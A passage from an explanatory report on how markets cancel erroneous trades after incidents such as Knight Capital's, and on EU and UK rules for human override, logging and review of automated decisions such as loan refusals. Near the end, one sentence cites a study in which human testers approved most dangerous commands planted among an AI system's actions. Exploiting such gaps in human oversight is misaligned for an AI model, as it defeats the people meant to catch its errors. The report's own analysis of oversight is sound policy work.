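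A dealer who fears that her purchase will be cancelled after she has resold the shares will stay out of a falling market, just when sellers most need buyers. If she knows the cut-off beforehand, she can refuse to buy below it or wait before reselling. Dealers couldn't do this on May 6 because the exchanges chose the 60% cut-off after the trades. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations*, a notice about the rule changes that followed, cites reports that the unclear guidelines and the unexplained 60% decision had added to investors' confusion.

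It is harder to establish how much trading such uncertainty prevents. The exchange operators evidently thought it mattered. After a turbulent day in August 2015 with 1,529 trading halts, they planned to align their cancellation rules to improve liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers, when trading resumed (Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016)). Their plan reflects informed opinion rather than a measurement of the effect.

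The 2010 reforms replaced much of the exchanges' discretion with fixed percentages, and Knight's case tested the new rules two years later. In a statement summarised in CMS's *SEC* (2012), SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that clear rules had given the market certainty about which trades the exchanges could cancel.

### Stopping bad orders before they trade

Price bands, introduced in 2013, prevent many of the trades that exchanges would once have cancelled. If a stock is at $20 with bands of $18 and $22, an order to buy at $30 can't trade above $22. If the price stays at a band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange must pause trading. The pause gives people time to look at the price, which can then move if the stock's value has really changed.

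The bands currently apply only in regular hours. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) extends a looser version to the new overnight sessions, with an expected start on December 6, 2026. The limits will be 20% above or below the reference price, with a minimum of $3 for stocks that closed at $1 or more, so a $10 stock could trade anywhere from $7 to $13 overnight. Cancellation still has a role with limits that wide. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026) records Nasdaq's plan to keep its rules on mistaken trades for the night session. Cboe, another exchange operator, filed changes to its own rule in September because of the new bands.

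Some exchanges add their own checks. MIAX Pearl (2025) describes a "trading collar" that stops an order from trading beyond a set distance. That distance is based partly on the same percentages that officers use afterwards to judge whether a trade was a mistake.

None of this would catch trades like most of Knight's, which were at plausible prices. Catching those requires a limit on the firm's total orders. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight had checks on orders entering its router but not enough on those leaving it, so nothing compared the 212 orders that went in with the millions that came out.

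Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. It later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

A stop switch is a backup for when a firm's own limits fail. After the Knight incident, an industry group proposed a switch at the exchange that would halt a broker whose trading volume passed a preset level, Markets Media reported. The level is hard to choose because a firm that handles a tenth of the market has very busy days, and a false alarm on one would cut off its customers. The switch also leaves completed trades in place, so the firm would still have to compensate for them by trading out of its position at market prices.

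In the EU, Article 48 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires exchanges to reject orders that exceed preset price and volume limits or are clearly erroneous. Exchanges must also be able to halt trading and, in exceptional cases, cancel, vary or correct a trade. The directive does not set percentage thresholds, as the American rules do. A related regulation, 2017/589, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders.

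### Who should bear the loss

Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, thought the rules were too strict. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) that there was "no reason to put a firm at risk" over a big mistake by some of its people. His argument has some force, because shareholders lost 70% of their stake and other firms had to rescue Knight, while some of those who traded with it made money only because its software was broken.

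Schapiro replied, in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes. Cancelling all four million trades would have moved much of the cost to people who had no part in the error, including any who had already resold the shares they bought or replaced the shares they sold. It would also have given brokers less reason to check their servers.

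Schapiro had the better case for most of the trades. A seller who gets 5% more than usual can't tell a faulty program from an eager buyer, but one who gets four times yesterday's price has good reason to suspect a mistake and should be slower to spend the money. A price threshold roughly separates these cases, but a seller who kept the cash gets the same ruling as one who had already reinvested it.

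Cancelling all of Knight's trades would not have restored the market to where it was. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and prices moved by more than 10%. An investor who bought one of those stocks from somebody else that morning may have overpaid because of Knight's orders. Cancelling Knight's trades would not have returned any of that money, because Knight wasn't a party to the investor's trade.

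## What European law requires: override, logs and human review

European law on automated decisions about people covers many more situations than US exchange rules, but it is much less exact than those rules, which set out who can cancel a mistaken trade, on what grounds and within how many minutes. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and the organisations that build and use them. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the people whose data an organisation processes.

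An automated loan refusal shows how the two laws work. Suppose a gardener applies on a bank's website for an €8,000 loan to buy a van. The bank's software gets her credit score from an agency, finds it below the bank's minimum and refuses her within seconds. The score is low because the agency still lists a €340 debt that she paid two years ago.

### The power to override

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, decides on public benefits or sets prices for health insurance. The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, so a system that only applies rules written by people, as Michigan's did, would probably fall outside the Act. The GDPR covers automated processing by both kinds of system.

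*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it) to design it so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The provider must also enable them to interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

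Only the bank's staff can use these powers. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to look at the gardener's application before the bank refuses it. It requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

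Article 14 also doesn't define a safe state for loan software. If a manager stops the system at noon, the bank could hold new applications for staff to review or reject them all. Holding them is safer for applicants, but neither choice reverses the refusals the system sent that morning.

### The bank's duties and its logs

The bank is the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces deployers' amended duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, also requires the bank to tell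 applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

High-risk systems must record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For a loan system, it gives only the purposes of the log, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. A bank could therefore log the gardener's score and the refusal but not the old debt that lowered the score.

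The records also last for different periods:

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | The provider and the bank, each for the logs it controls | Normally at least six months, but banks keep them with their records under financial services law |
| Technical documentation of the system | The provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| The gardener's application, score and debt record | The bank and the credit agency | No fixed period in the GDPR, which allows them to keep personal data only as long as they need it |

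Six months is a short time to keep logs when people discover mistakes by accident. If the gardener learns about the debt only when a second lender refuses her eight months later, the first bank's log may be gone, unless financial rules required the bank to keep it longer. The technical documentation will still exist, but it describes how the system works in general, so it can't show what happened to her application.

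A log also has to be retrievable. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that mid-sized companies often can't prove that their retention policies cover a specific AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, postponed them, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

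One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German consultancy usd, describes the new timetable as linked to the standards, but the amended Act contains only fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, published on November 20, 2026, still gives those dates and advises companies not to plan on another extension.

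Even then, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs its loan software in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could avoid the new duties indefinitely. Systems intended for use by public authorities have no permanent exemption, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as their deadline.

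### When a credit score is a decision

For now, the gardener has to rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

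These rights cover only decisions that are "solely" automated, which could give the bank a reason to add a clerk who approves every refusal without reading it. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities rule out such token involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant data.

Dividing a decision between two companies could have created another loophole. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. It also withheld details of its calculation as a trade secret. If Article 22 had covered only the bank's step, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant under these rules, and the bank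 couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen.

The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* explains that the judges feared a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22.

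The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly". A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores would almost certainly meet the test. A lender that refuses 60% of them after looking at their income and savings might not, even though a wrong score could still determine the outcome in some of those cases.

That line matters less for consumer loans. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. An applicant can ask the lender for an explanation, give their own view and request a review, and the lender must mention these rights when it refuses a loan. But the directive protects only people who borrow for purposes outside their trade, business or profession, so the gardener, who needs the van for her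 work, probably can't rely on it.

### An explanation she can use

An explanation helps the gardener only if it mentions the debt. She can send the receipt if she is told "your score fell because of an unpaid €340 debt", but "your score was below our minimum" gives her nothing to check.

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect them in ways they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that these explanations must enable consumers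 to challenge decisions effectively.

It isn't clear whether the gardener can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the amendment postponed. But the article depends on the high-risk category, and the rules that define that category don't apply until December 2027.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, expects this to limit its practical effect. The GDPR already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice applied this to an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company had to explain clearly how it had used her data to reach the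 result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless one of the three exceptions applies. The UK now generally permits them if the organisation provides safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face restrictions close to the old ones.

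The safeguards are similar to the EU's. An organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The gardener could therefore still ask a British bank to review its refusal. But unlike a bank in the EU, it wouldn't first have to show that it needed to automate the decision or had her explicit consent.

The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the definition itself addresses token human review. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which means the threshold could change. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts, so the position of UK credit agencies is less certain.

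Article 22 may change in the EU too. The Commission's 2025 reform package, which produced the AI Act amendment, also included proposals to reword parts of the GDPR. These proposals are not yet law, and usd expects an agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

### Reversing the refusal and repairing the harm

Suppose the gardener gets her explanation and sends the receipt, and a bank employee approves the loan five weeks after the refusal. By then, she has lost a €500 deposit on the van because she couldn't pay the balance. She has also turned down two jobs that she needed the van for.

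| What went wrong | Who can correct it | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lists a paid debt as unpaid | The agency | It must correct the record and tell those who received it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (GDPR, Articles 16 and 19) |
| The bank refused the loan | Bank staff with authority to approve it | A human review if Article 22 applies, but no guarantee of a loan |
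| The software may misjudge other applicants | The provider | If the system breaches the AI Act, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (AI Act, Article 20) |
| She lost her deposit and two jobs | The bank or the agency, by paying her | Compensation if a breach of the GDPR caused the loss (GDPR, Article 82) |

The duty to correct the agency's record comes closest to undoing the mistake's effects, because it also covers the copies that other lenders received. But it applies only to the data, so those lenders don't have to reconsider loans they refused because of the mistake.

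The provider's duty under Article 20 covers the system's future operation. If the provider repairs a faulty scoring model in March, the article doesn't require the bank to reconsider the applicants it refused in January. Michigan corrected tens of thousands of fraud findings only because its agency reviewed cases that nobody had appealed.

The gardener may not get compensation for the deposit. A mistaken decision isn't automatically a breach of the law, as with a wrongly removed post under the Digital Services Act. She would have to prove a breach, such as the agency's failure to keep its data accurate, and show that it caused her loss. Hiring a lawyer probably isn't worth it for a €500 claim.

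### Can the reviewer judge the score?

All of this depends on a reviewer who can recognise a wrong refusal. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), an analysis of 41 policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, so requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and shifts blame for the results onto the reviewer.

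Some of the evidence comes from his own experiments with Yiling Chen, in which members of the public predicted loan defaults and the behaviour of criminal defendants with help from an algorithm. Participants couldn't reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. They were online volunteers rather than loan officers, so trained staff might do better. But the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands planted there, which were a much more obvious kind of error.

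*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 of the AI Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see oversight "as a panacea".

The counterargument is that these failures reflect poor conditions for review, which an organisation can change. The AI Act already requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority. IAPP adds that an organisation chart doesn't count as a control, and that a company should be able to produce practical evidence, including the reviewer's name, the events that trigger intervention and a record of what happened.

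Reviewers with expertise and access to new documents change outcomes. In the Texas Medicare pilot, physicians approved many requests that the first step had not, though that doesn't prove their decisions were right. In the gardener's case, the receipt matters more than general training about automation bias, because a clerk who sees only the score can't tell that the debt is paid.

The reviewer also needs time, which Article 26 covers only if "support" includes it. Suppose the bank refuses 300 applications a day and has two reviewers who each work seven and a half hours. If they review every refusal, they have three minutes for each, and allowing 15 minutes would take ten reviewers. If they review only the 5% of refusals that applicants contest, they have an hour for each, but nobody reviews the other 285.

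Green would require an organisation to justify using an algorithm for the decision, and to show that its form of oversight works, before it uses the system. A bank could test its reviewers by planting errors in the cases they review and giving them only the time they normally have. If they miss most of the errors, the bank should improve the review or stop automating those refusals, because a reviewer's signature wouldn't make the refusals more accurate.
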